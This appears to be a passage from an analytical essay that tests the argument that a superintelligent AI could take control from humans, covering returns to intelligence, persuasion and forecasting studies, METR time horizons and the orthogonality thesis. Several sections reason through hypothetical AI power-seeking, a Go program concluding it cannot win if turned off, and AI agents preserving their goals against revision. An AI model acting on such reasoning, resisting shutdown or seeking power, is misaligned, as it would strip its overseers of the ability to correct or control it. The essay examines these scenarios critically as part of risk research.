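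The results are impressive, but they don't measure power. In *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), Lubinski, Benbow and Kell report on two groups of gifted children four decades later. Of the participants, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university, 2.4 per cent were attorneys at major firms or organisations and 2.3 per cent were top executives at well-known companies. These rates are far higher than in the general population, but more than 90 per cent of the participants held none of the three positions, and some of them surely didn't want to.

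### Beyond the human range

Researchers call a sample restricted in range when it covers only part of the scale. If a restaurant hires only applicants from the top tenth on its aptitude test, the scores can't predict much about who cooks well there, because the cooks all have nearly the same score. The owner might wrongly conclude that the test is useless. In the general population, intelligence and education correlate at 0.56. In a group with only half the usual spread in intelligence, the correlation would drop to about 0.32, even if each extra point of intelligence still brought as much extra education. A weak correlation among chief executives or professors is therefore poor evidence that ability doesn't matter.

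For claims about superintelligence, the whole human species is a sample with a restricted range. The studies show roughly what happens between a low human score and a very high one, but the trend may not hold outside that range. A five-year-old who is 110 cm tall and grows 6 cm a year would be 3.2 metres tall at 40 if growth continued at that rate. Somebody who had only ever heated water from 20 to 90 degrees would have no reason to expect it to boil. So it would be a mistake to infer from the income figures that a vastly more intelligent agent would get only slightly more of what it wants, or from the studies of precocious children that the gains continue forever.

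People also share limits that have nothing to do with intelligence. Everyone in Strenze's data had one body, needed sleep, could work for perhaps 40 years and could not copy themselves. These limits restrict how much a person can gain from being intelligent, and some of them would not apply to an intelligent program.

Patel makes a related point about groups, citing the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals but strongly correlated with how well countries do. Patel argues that this is because intelligence also benefits other people. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than it sounds, because rich countries have better schools and healthier children, which would raise test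 scores even if IQ had no effect on wealth. Still, the comparison suggests that automated companies full of capable AI systems may matter more than a single genius machine, as Patel expects.

### Children, apes and lost explorers

Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. Bostrom's 2014 book makes the same observation about gorillas. Many people who worry about AI treat this as the best evidence for step 2, and it at least involves a larger gap in intelligence than any between humans. They argue that a modest improvement in brains gave one ape species control over all the others, so a machine much more intelligent than us could gain the same control over us.

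The evidence that humans are an influential species is overwhelming. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) notes that the human population may have been only a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago and is now more than eight billion, but goes on to attack the conclusion. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest, so it must have brought benefits large enough to outweigh this energy use.

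The rival explanation is mostly cultural. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) that people owe their dominance less to individual brainpower than to learning from one another, which lets useful knowledge build up over generations. He describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1845, for example, Sir John Franklin sailed for the Arctic with two of the Royal Navy's best-equipped ships. The ice trapped them, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries. The sailors' brains were as good as anyone's, but they didn't know how to hunt seals through the ice. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book on intelligence, Vinding similarly describes human ingenuity as one component in a huge system of tools that people use to build better tools.

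The timing supports this. By Klotz's figures, our species existed for about 290,000 years before it developed agriculture, then took another 10,000 to build nuclear weapons. If intelligence alone had been enough, it is hard to see why people lived without farming for about 97 per cent of that time.

But chimpanzees had just as long and never developed farming. Something about the human mind must have made the accumulation possible, and researchers disagree about whether it was general intelligence or a special talent for learning from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger, and others were social, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger. The children and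 the chimpanzees both succeeded about 68 per cent of the time on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children succeeded about 74 per cent of the time and the chimpanzees about 36 per cent.

That is what we would expect if humans start out with a gift for social learning rather than with better brains overall. One weakness is that the apes had to learn from humans, while the children could learn from their own species. The children were also still early in their development. A ten-year-old would easily beat a chimpanzee at physical puzzles too, but a test at that age couldn't separate the two explanations, because the child would already have had ten years of instruction.

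If Henrich and Vinding are mostly right, greater intelligence didn't automatically give humans control of chimpanzees, and it wouldn't automatically give AI control of humans. Humans needed a very long time and a great many cooperating people to gain that control. But an AI system doesn't have to wait 290,000 years for a culture to build up. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and copies of a program can pass on what they learn much faster than parents can teach children.

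The comparison with chimpanzees is also misleading because chimpanzees had no accumulated technology to use against people. An AI that wanted control over humans would face opponents with the same libraries it learned from, as well as factories, police forces and other computers. The AI's advantage over humans with these resources is what matters, and it could be much smaller than the AI's advantage over a human brain alone.

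### Four hundred and fifty million years of horseshoe crabs

Klotz, of Stuttgart Media University, doubts that general intelligence is much of an advantage. He judges intelligence by how long the organisms that have it survive, because he wants a measure that doesn't favour what humans are good at. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for about three billion.

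Klotz's second line of evidence is mass extinctions. When an asteroid hit the Earth 66 million years ago, about 76 per cent of all species died out. Species were more likely to survive if they were small, ate many kinds of food, or lived in burrows or water. Mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards. Klotz also cites a study which found that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. However, another study found that larger-brained birds die at lower rates. A trait can therefore help individuals survive while endangering their species.

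His third argument is that general intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the existence of the species using it, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change. He considers this a consequence of intelligence itself, since the understanding that lets a species change its environment also lets it cause damage it can't foresee. He thinks even an AI with exactly the goals its makers intended would have this problem.

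The first comparison is lopsided because it sets a single species, *Homo sapiens*, against horseshoe crabs, a group of related species that are mostly long extinct, and cyanobacteria, a vast branch of life. A fairer comparison would be between horseshoe crabs and vertebrates, which are even older. Klotz concedes that the long-lived groups are the survivors and that many others without intelligence have died out. The mass extinctions are weak evidence about general intelligence, because no species had it at the time. Cyanobacteria may also be less harmless than they seem, since they filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life of the time. Some geologists think this set off an ice age that nearly covered the planet.

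The bigger problem for step 2 is that a species can survive without having much control. Horseshoe crabs' ancestors outlived the dinosaurs, but drug companies now catch the crabs by the hundred thousand and drain some of their blood to test vaccines for contamination, and the crabs can't stop them. Even the nuclear arsenals count against Klotz here, since the ability to destroy most large animals on Earth, including ourselves, is an extreme form of the ability to bring about outcomes. An AI system that gained control over humanity and then destroyed itself within a century would be a failure by his measure, but humans would still have lost control to it.

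Klotz claims only that the long-run value of general intelligence is an open question, which is reasonable. His third argument also identifies a gap in step 2. If every agent becomes more capable, they don't necessarily get more of what they want, because they may use their abilities against each other. Each government that built nuclear weapons wanted to be safer, but together they created a danger that none of them wanted.

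## What limits what a more intelligent agent can achieve?

Rival governments can stop each other from getting what they want, but even an agent without rivals faces limits. No amount of intelligence would let it predict a fair lottery. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses against a ten-year-old who knows the game could only draw. So whether more intelligence makes an agent better able to achieve its ends, as step 2 of the argument claims, depends on the ends and the obstacles.

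### Twenty more days of weather

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is 128 times its original size. That takes seven doublings, so the forecast is good for 14 days. If somebody then builds instruments that are a thousand times more accurate, the error needs about ten more doublings to become just as large, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The forecast now lasts 34 days. In general, it lasts

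*T* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*),

where *d* is the doubling time, *e* is the initial error and *E* is the largest tolerable error. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days, and it would have to come from better measurements, not from thinking harder about the old ones. (The real atmosphere may be worse. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in its smallest swirls double much faster.)

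In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei considers three bodies moving under one another's gravity. He thinks even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict their motion only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.

But an agent can often get what it wants without a long forecast. A farmer with a greenhouse doesn't need to know whether it will hail in June. Chaos can even help an agent that can intervene, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s NASA used the combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet with very little fuel.

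### One more move ahead

A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves. Looking two turns ahead, one for each player, means considering 1,225 possibilities. Looking four turns ahead means considering about 1.5 million, and six turns about 1.8 billion. Since each further turn multiplies the work by 35, a computer a million times faster could look only about four turns further ahead.

Better methods help more than this suggests. A technique called alpha-beta pruning skips moves that can't affect the decision, and at best it cuts the multiplier from 35 to about 6. The same millionfold speed-up then lets a program look nearly eight turns further ahead. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned which moves were worth examining by playing against itself. It beat a leading conventional chess program while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

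Some problems have no pattern to learn. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to go through every 128-bit encryption key, and each extra bit would double the time. As far as anyone knows, there is no clever way to guess a properly chosen key. But a hard problem blocks an agent only if there is no easier way to the same end, and a thief can still steal the key or trick its owner into handing it over. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, repeats the computer scientist James Mickens's joke that Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, would get around encryption by replacing your phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium.

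### Waiting for the mice

Suppose a team developing a drug needs 20 experiments on mice, each depending on the result of the one before. Each experiment takes a month, and the scientists need another month to work out what to do next, so the project takes 40 months. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would finish in 20 months. Making it more intelligent would help only if it could then do fewer experiments, run several at once or get the same information faster. If it needed only five experiments, the project would take five months.

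Sometimes a lack of data limits progress. Amodei points out that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. At other times the limit is a lack of ideas. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks many more talented researchers could make discoveries this important ten times as often, or even faster. He used to work in biology, so this is an informed guess, but CRISPR looks obvious partly because it worked, and nobody counts the other oddities in bacteria that researchers could have spent their careers on without success.

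Learning from experience takes time too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which mastered its games in hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades. Developers can't let a car crash a million times to learn, the way a program can lose a million games of chess without hurting anyone. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, so AI may simply need to learn more from each example. That is a fair point, although teenagers already have 16 years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do before their first lesson.

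Materials and energy also limit what an agent can achieve. A perfect design for a power station produces no electricity until somebody supplies the land, steel and workers to build it. Physics also sets absolute limits, since nothing travels faster than light and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. But today's chips use far more than that minimum, so an AI would run short of money or electricity long before it reached those limits.

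### Permission and opposition

Some goals require other people's consent, such as getting a drug approved or a treaty signed. Amodei lists nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that work well but that regulation or misplaced fears have held back. He adds that an aligned AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get around such obstacles. Unlike gravity, laws constrain only agents that respect them or that someone can stop, so they offer the least protection against the kind of AI that people worry about.

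Institutions can also lose control by handing decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, and cite a hospital tool that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The AI Futures Project responds with a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. Both could be right, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion gives it some influence over one decision but not control of the hospital.

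Opponents differ from other obstacles, such as the weather, because they react to what an agent does. A bank, for example, changes its locks after a burglary. To beat a human opponent, an AI would have to keep finding new weaknesses faster than people could fix them.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei puts these limits into a single framework. Economists call the amount that one more unit of labour or capital adds its marginal return. For example, more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. He suggests asking in the same way how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon.

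He rejects two extreme answers: that a superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, and that it would add very little because data and social obstacles determine the pace. He expects other factors to limit intelligence severely at first, but expects it to find ways around many of them over time, for instance by building a bigger particle accelerator or experimenting on cells instead of animals.

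The AI Amodei describes is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that he gives no argument for progress stopping around the level of the best humans. In a footnote, Amodei accepts that AI will probably help to build still more powerful AI, but he expects a smaller effect than people might imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish. This is convincing for curing diseases, where even a very intelligent AI has to wait for the results of experiments on mice, but less convincing for a struggle between an AI and people, because such delays would slow the people too.

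### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather avoid discussing intelligence because they think power is what matters. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Henrich and Vinding, they attribute human power mainly to knowledge and tools, which they think make us, in a sense, "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe the danger as a sequence in which more capability leads to more power, which leads to a loss of human control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that more capable systems will inevitably gain more power, so they try to make powerful systems harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep more capable systems from gaining that power, through methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic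 shut-offs and giving each system access only to what it needs for its job.

They also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who work with AI. But they concede that in chess a person with a computer can hardly do better than play whatever the computer recommends. Such a person is a strong player only as long as the recommendations are good. To count the AI's abilities as part of humanity's strength, we have to assume it will keep working for us, which steps 3 to 5 of the argument challenge.

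Their other reason for doubt is that few real tasks resemble chess. Narayanan, in slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, says that chess players run into limits on computation, writers into limits intrinsic to writing, and medical researchers into limits on knowledge. He and Kapoor think that people are already close to the best possible performance in many areas. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

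In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the core of their thesis is a view of how AI affects society, rather than any specific impact. A failed prediction would not refute the thesis, but it would weaken their case that people are close to the ceiling. They also exclude military AI, which leaves out an obvious kind of contest for power.

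### How far below the ceiling are people?

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, shows what a ceiling looks like. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

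For an event with a 70 per cent chance, a perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and scores 0.21 on average. A forecaster who says 60 per cent scores 0.22, which is only slightly worse. Narayanan and Kapoor call the 0.21 irreducible error.

But the irreducible error depends on what the forecaster knows. The same election might be 95 per cent certain to someone who has seen a candidate's private polls, and the best average score would then be about 0.05. A more capable agent could therefore beat the earlier limit by finding information that others had missed, if any exists.

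The AI Futures Project agrees that there are ceilings but sees no reason for them to be at the human level. It argues that a writer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. By 2010 the best were individual "superforecasters", whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified by their consistently good predictions, and later the best were teams of superforecasters. Treating today's record as the limit would be like seeing the fastest human run at 25 miles per hour and concluding that this is the speed of light.

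This is a good reason not to assume that people have reached the limit, but it doesn't show that they are far below it, because each new record may beat the last by less. The AI Futures Project concedes that there may not be much room for improvement in forecasting.

A small advantage can be enough to win a contest with many rounds. An AI that wins each round with a probability of 52 per cent has an 89 per cent chance of winning most of 1,000 rounds, and is almost certain to win most of 10,000. Trading on financial markets is a bit like this. Seizing power looks more like a few large gambles, where a 52 per cent chance is little better than a coin toss and the loser may not get another try.

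### Sixteen hours

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon" by finding how long a task takes skilled people when the model fails at it half the time. The tasks mostly involve software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, at 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent. In May METR estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer, so 16 hours is the limit of the test and not necessarily of the model.

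These results show that the models' skill has grown very quickly, but not that they can achieve much outside the test, because the tasks have clear goals and usually nobody is trying to stop the model. A 50 per cent success rate is also low for many purposes. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model in which an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. On that assumption, an AI that succeeds 50 per cent of the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of 14 minutes. An agent can be less reliable if it can retry after a failure than if its first failure gets it caught.

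### Debaters and fundraisers

An agent can get around some of the human obstacles by persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on persuading a total of 6,923 people, run by researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. In the first three, participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again.

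The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for an average of eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI shifted them by a further 4.6 points. Most of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, the AI still shifted opinions by about 4 points more than they did.

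The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its conversations contained about 12 factual claims instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so it seems to have depended on the number of claims rather than their truth.

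Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the slowness of humans is irrelevant in most areas, but in text conversations it seems to account for most of the gap between the debaters and the AI. However, the debaters had no AI to help them. If they had been able to paste in its replies, they would presumably have done about as well as the AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI should be compared with humans who can use it.

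In the fourth experiment, an AI and 18 professional fundraisers asked participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the fundraisers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. The AI therefore achieved an end, although a very small one, as well as showing a skill.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, treats Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. The persuasion study doesn't refute their persuasion prediction as they worded it. They had already dismissed a similar test with a £20 bonus, arguing that people often give to charity voluntarily. A real test would require persuading people to do something that harmed them, which few ethics committees would approve.

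Most of the effect on opinions also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. An AI that wanted lasting influence would probably have to talk to people repeatedly. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, which makes this easier.

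### Eighth place

The evidence on forecasting is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but it is changing quickly. In summer 2025 a system from the company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament humans had previously dominated. That October the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters still led its ForecastBench test, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best AI model. If the trend continued, AI would match them around the end of 2026.

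Catching up with human forecasters would not yet mean that AI meaningfully outperforms teams of trained people. Even clearly beating those teams would only show skill at forecasting, since correctly forecasting an election doesn't change who wins it. A forecaster gains power by acting on the forecast before others do. Gardner, in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, expects AI to make top-tier forecasts available to everyone soon. If he is right, good forecasts will help everyone plan without giving anyone much of an advantage.

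### 180 per cent more code

In software development, making one part of the job much faster can raise finished output by much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40 per cent. Interactive coding agents brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and the number of releases by 30 per cent.

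Commits are evidence of activity, and perhaps of skill. Releases are closer to what developers want to achieve, and for each release they now made more than twice as many commits as before. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the parts of the work that still depend on people. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula with this elasticity, if AI effort *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and have equal weight, output is

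*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling AI effort increases output by 21 per cent. Making it infinite increases output by only 26 per cent, because human effort becomes the limit. Doubling both AI and human effort doubles output.

The equal weights are only an illustration, and the elasticity describes how developers worked with the tools they had. If AI took over reviewing, testing and releasing too, the human bottleneck would matter much less. But users would still be scarce. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. If total usage doesn't grow, developers can win users from each other but can't all gain at once.

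## Does intelligence bring goals of its own?

Step 3 of the argument is that a highly intelligent system will have goals. Many critics think this step wrongly gives machines the ambitions of apes. On the December 2025 podcast where he called general intelligence "complete BS", LeCun also said that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are "two different things", as The Decoder reports.

### Elephants, orangutans and shmoos

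LeCun had given his reasons in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. Natural selection gave even the simplest animals an instinct to survive. Our ancestors were social and often violent primates, and intelligence helped them gain rank and have offspring, so we tend to assume that intelligence and the drive to dominate belong together. But intelligence may help an animal dominate without making it want to, just as horns help an animal win fights without making it want to fight. AI systems did not evolve, so in Zador and LeCun's view they can be intelligent without an instinct to survive or dominate.

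Their evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear pecking order, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The elephants are the better example because the two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent but differ greatly in how much they care about rank. The orangutan example is weaker because the males sometimes fight over females. In both species, the animals compete when they gain something by winning, and LeCun's opponents could use that point too.

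Zador and LeCun add that people who seek power are rarely the smartest. This is weak evidence, since the smartest people are rare in any large group. (Strenze's averages show a modest link between intelligence and becoming a leader.)

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same argument in *We’re told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He thinks people who fear a robot uprising confuse intelligence with motivation, when "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He points out that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to swoop down and carry off cattle. He adds that a designed intelligence could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that willingly barbecue themselves for people to eat. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes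 his complaint that such fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

This argument is convincing but incomplete. Intelligence has no built-in drive for power, and the fact that clever humans want power is not a good enough reason to expect that an AI will. But an agent without such a drive can still want power as a means to its goals, just as people fill out tax returns without any drive to do so. Jet planes are a poor comparison because they have no goals that cattle would help them achieve. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* was disappointed that Pinker had debated the subject for years without showing that he knew about instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful.

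An AI system could also acquire a drive like ambition without evolving it. Language models learn from text written by ambitious humans, and reinforcement learning keeps whatever behaviour scores well, so a system might pick up something like ambition from either. That wouldn't show that intelligence brings the drive, but it does mean we can't rule the drive out just because a system didn't evolve.

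Zador and LeCun conclude that even in the worst case the robots will stay under our command, because intelligence can serve whatever goals we set. That conclusion holds only if developers can reliably give a system the goals they intend. Pinker thinks a brilliant AI wouldn't make stupid mistakes about what we wanted, since working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. But he also argues that goals are separate from intelligence. If that's right, an AI could, like a con man with his victim, understand exactly what its makers wanted and not care.

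### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom turned the separation between intelligence and goals into a general principle, the orthogonality thesis, according to which an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, meaning something it values for its own sake. His examples of strange final goals are counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible.

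The orthogonality thesis takes its name from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles. If intelligence were plotted on one axis and final goals on the other, every point would represent a possible mind. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that either intelligence or goals fit on a single axis. They take the words "more or less" in the thesis to exclude paradoxical cases, such as a mind whose goal is to make itself stupid.

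The expected-utility formula shows why the thesis is plausible. Suppose a delivery-planning program calculates that a van has a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time by the northern road and a 60 per cent chance by the southern one. If an on-time delivery is worth 1 and a late one 0, the northern road scores 0.9 and the southern road 0.6, so the program picks the northern road. If someone swaps the two values, so that only late deliveries count, the northern road scores 0.1 and the southern road 0.4, so the program picks the southern road. Its knowledge of the roads and its method of choosing are as good as before.

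This works so neatly only because the formula keeps the probabilities and the values apart. A brain or a language model has no separate component for values that someone could tamper with.

This view also has an older philosophical basis in David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing that it will rain makes you take an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. If Hume was right, no amount of knowledge could by itself give a mind a new final goal.

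Bostrom says Hume's view supports the thesis but isn't necessary for it. His reason, quoted in *The domain of orthogonality*, is that even if everyone who fully understood morality would feel moved to follow it, an agent could be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. This makes the thesis very hard to refute, but only because it uses "intelligence" in Bostrom's thin sense.

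### Possible, likely or out of our hands

People use the orthogonality thesis to defend three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that highly intelligent minds with strange or terrible goals are possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible both in theory and physically. The theoretical claim is easy to accept, because a theoretical agent like AIXI will pursue any reward.

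The possibility of such minds doesn't make them likely, just as a shuffled pack of cards could end up in perfect order but probably won't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects what he calls the practical version of the thesis. As quoted in *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, he argues that anyone who accepts it can't regard education and knowledge as ways of making people morally better. But education could improve people by showing them where to apply some sympathy they already have for others, which a machine might lack.

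Dung, a philosopher, repeats another of Aaronson's observations, that few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the scientists who fled, including Einstein, were Jewish or had Jewish families, and needed no special insight to see that they should leave. And two winners of the Nobel Prize in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis.

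*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) describes an argument by the philosopher Peter Railton based on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Railton suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, training might not produce a very capable system without a moral sense, even though such a system is possible in principle. This is a reasonable hypothesis about people, but no one knows how far it applies to machines.

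Orthogonality doesn't support the remaining claim, that developers have no control over the goals a system ends up with. If intelligence can go with any goal, it can also go with a harmless one. Orthogonality also doesn't support Zador and LeCun's confidence that AI will serve the goals we set. How well training instils a chosen goal is an engineering question, and Dung says his defence of the thesis doesn't answer it.

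Bostrom and Pinker agree on this point, though people usually cite them against each other. If intelligence by itself produced a drive for power, a highly intelligent mind without that drive would be impossible, and the orthogonality thesis would be false. An argument from orthogonality to power-seeking therefore needs another premise, which step 4 is meant to supply. Orthogonality doesn't establish step 3 either, because it concerns which goals can accompany intelligence, not whether an intelligent system must have any.

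### Would it see that paperclips are pointless?

Some people expect intelligence to bring good goals rather than dangerous ones. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that better performance makes an AI system more moral. Müller and Cannon have a more careful version, which they direct at an argument with two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
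2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The argument concludes from these premises that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. Logicians call this equivocation. For example, feathers are light, and what is light can't be dark, but it doesn't follow that feathers can't be dark. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goal the system has.

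If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, Müller and Cannon see no reason to believe that a superintelligent system could have just any goal. People sometimes think about their goals, change them and act on the change. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that it was a waste of a life. An intellect far beyond ours in virtually every domain should also be able to reconsider its goals.

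Now suppose we mean instrumental intelligence throughout. AlphaZero is superhuman at chess and Go, but it threatens nobody because it can't consider anything beyond the board. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realizes it would play better if it had more electricity and pursued other, very different goals. It would have to look beyond the game to realize this, which Müller and Cannon call widening the frame. They list thoughts that a vastly improved Go program might have, including "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". People who warn about AI expect it to have the first thought but never the second, and Müller and Cannon find that distinction arbitrary.

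### Häggström and the mountain of paperclips

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. A superintelligence would certainly be able to reflect on its final goal, he writes, though nobody knows how often it would do so.

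An AI considering a new goal would judge it by the goal it already has. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and something prompts it to ask whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It still wants paperclips, so it will ask which choice leads to more of them, and the answer is nearly always to keep its current goal. Dung makes the same point with a football player who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, which would be bad for his team.

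There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that captures the paperclip maker and can read its goals. It threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless its captive switches to protecting ecosystems, and promises in return to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The captive does the sum and rewrites its goal. (Even this change of heart is for the sake of paperclips.)

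On Müller and Cannon's list of thoughts, Häggström distinguishes between being able to consider a claim and accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. The list also includes the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false, and a superintelligent Go program wouldn't believe it. If it means more suffering in the world, the program could easily see that the claim is true but wouldn't care.

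The objection mostly fails as a charge of equivocation. The argument about risk can define intelligence throughout as skill at planning in a very wide range of situations, including those that involve people. Such skill could make a system hard to control, and it doesn't guarantee good goals. Widening the frame is also different from questioning the final goal, as one of Müller and Cannon's examples shows. They contrast a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering which battles matter and may decide to lose one. But the general does all this to win the war, without having to ask whether her side deserves to win.

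The objection still has some force, though. Häggström assumes that the AI has one stable final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a brilliant paperclip maker couldn't see that other things matter more. Häggström answered that if it did see this, making paperclips would never have been its real goal. He admits that there is "a bit of circularity" in this.

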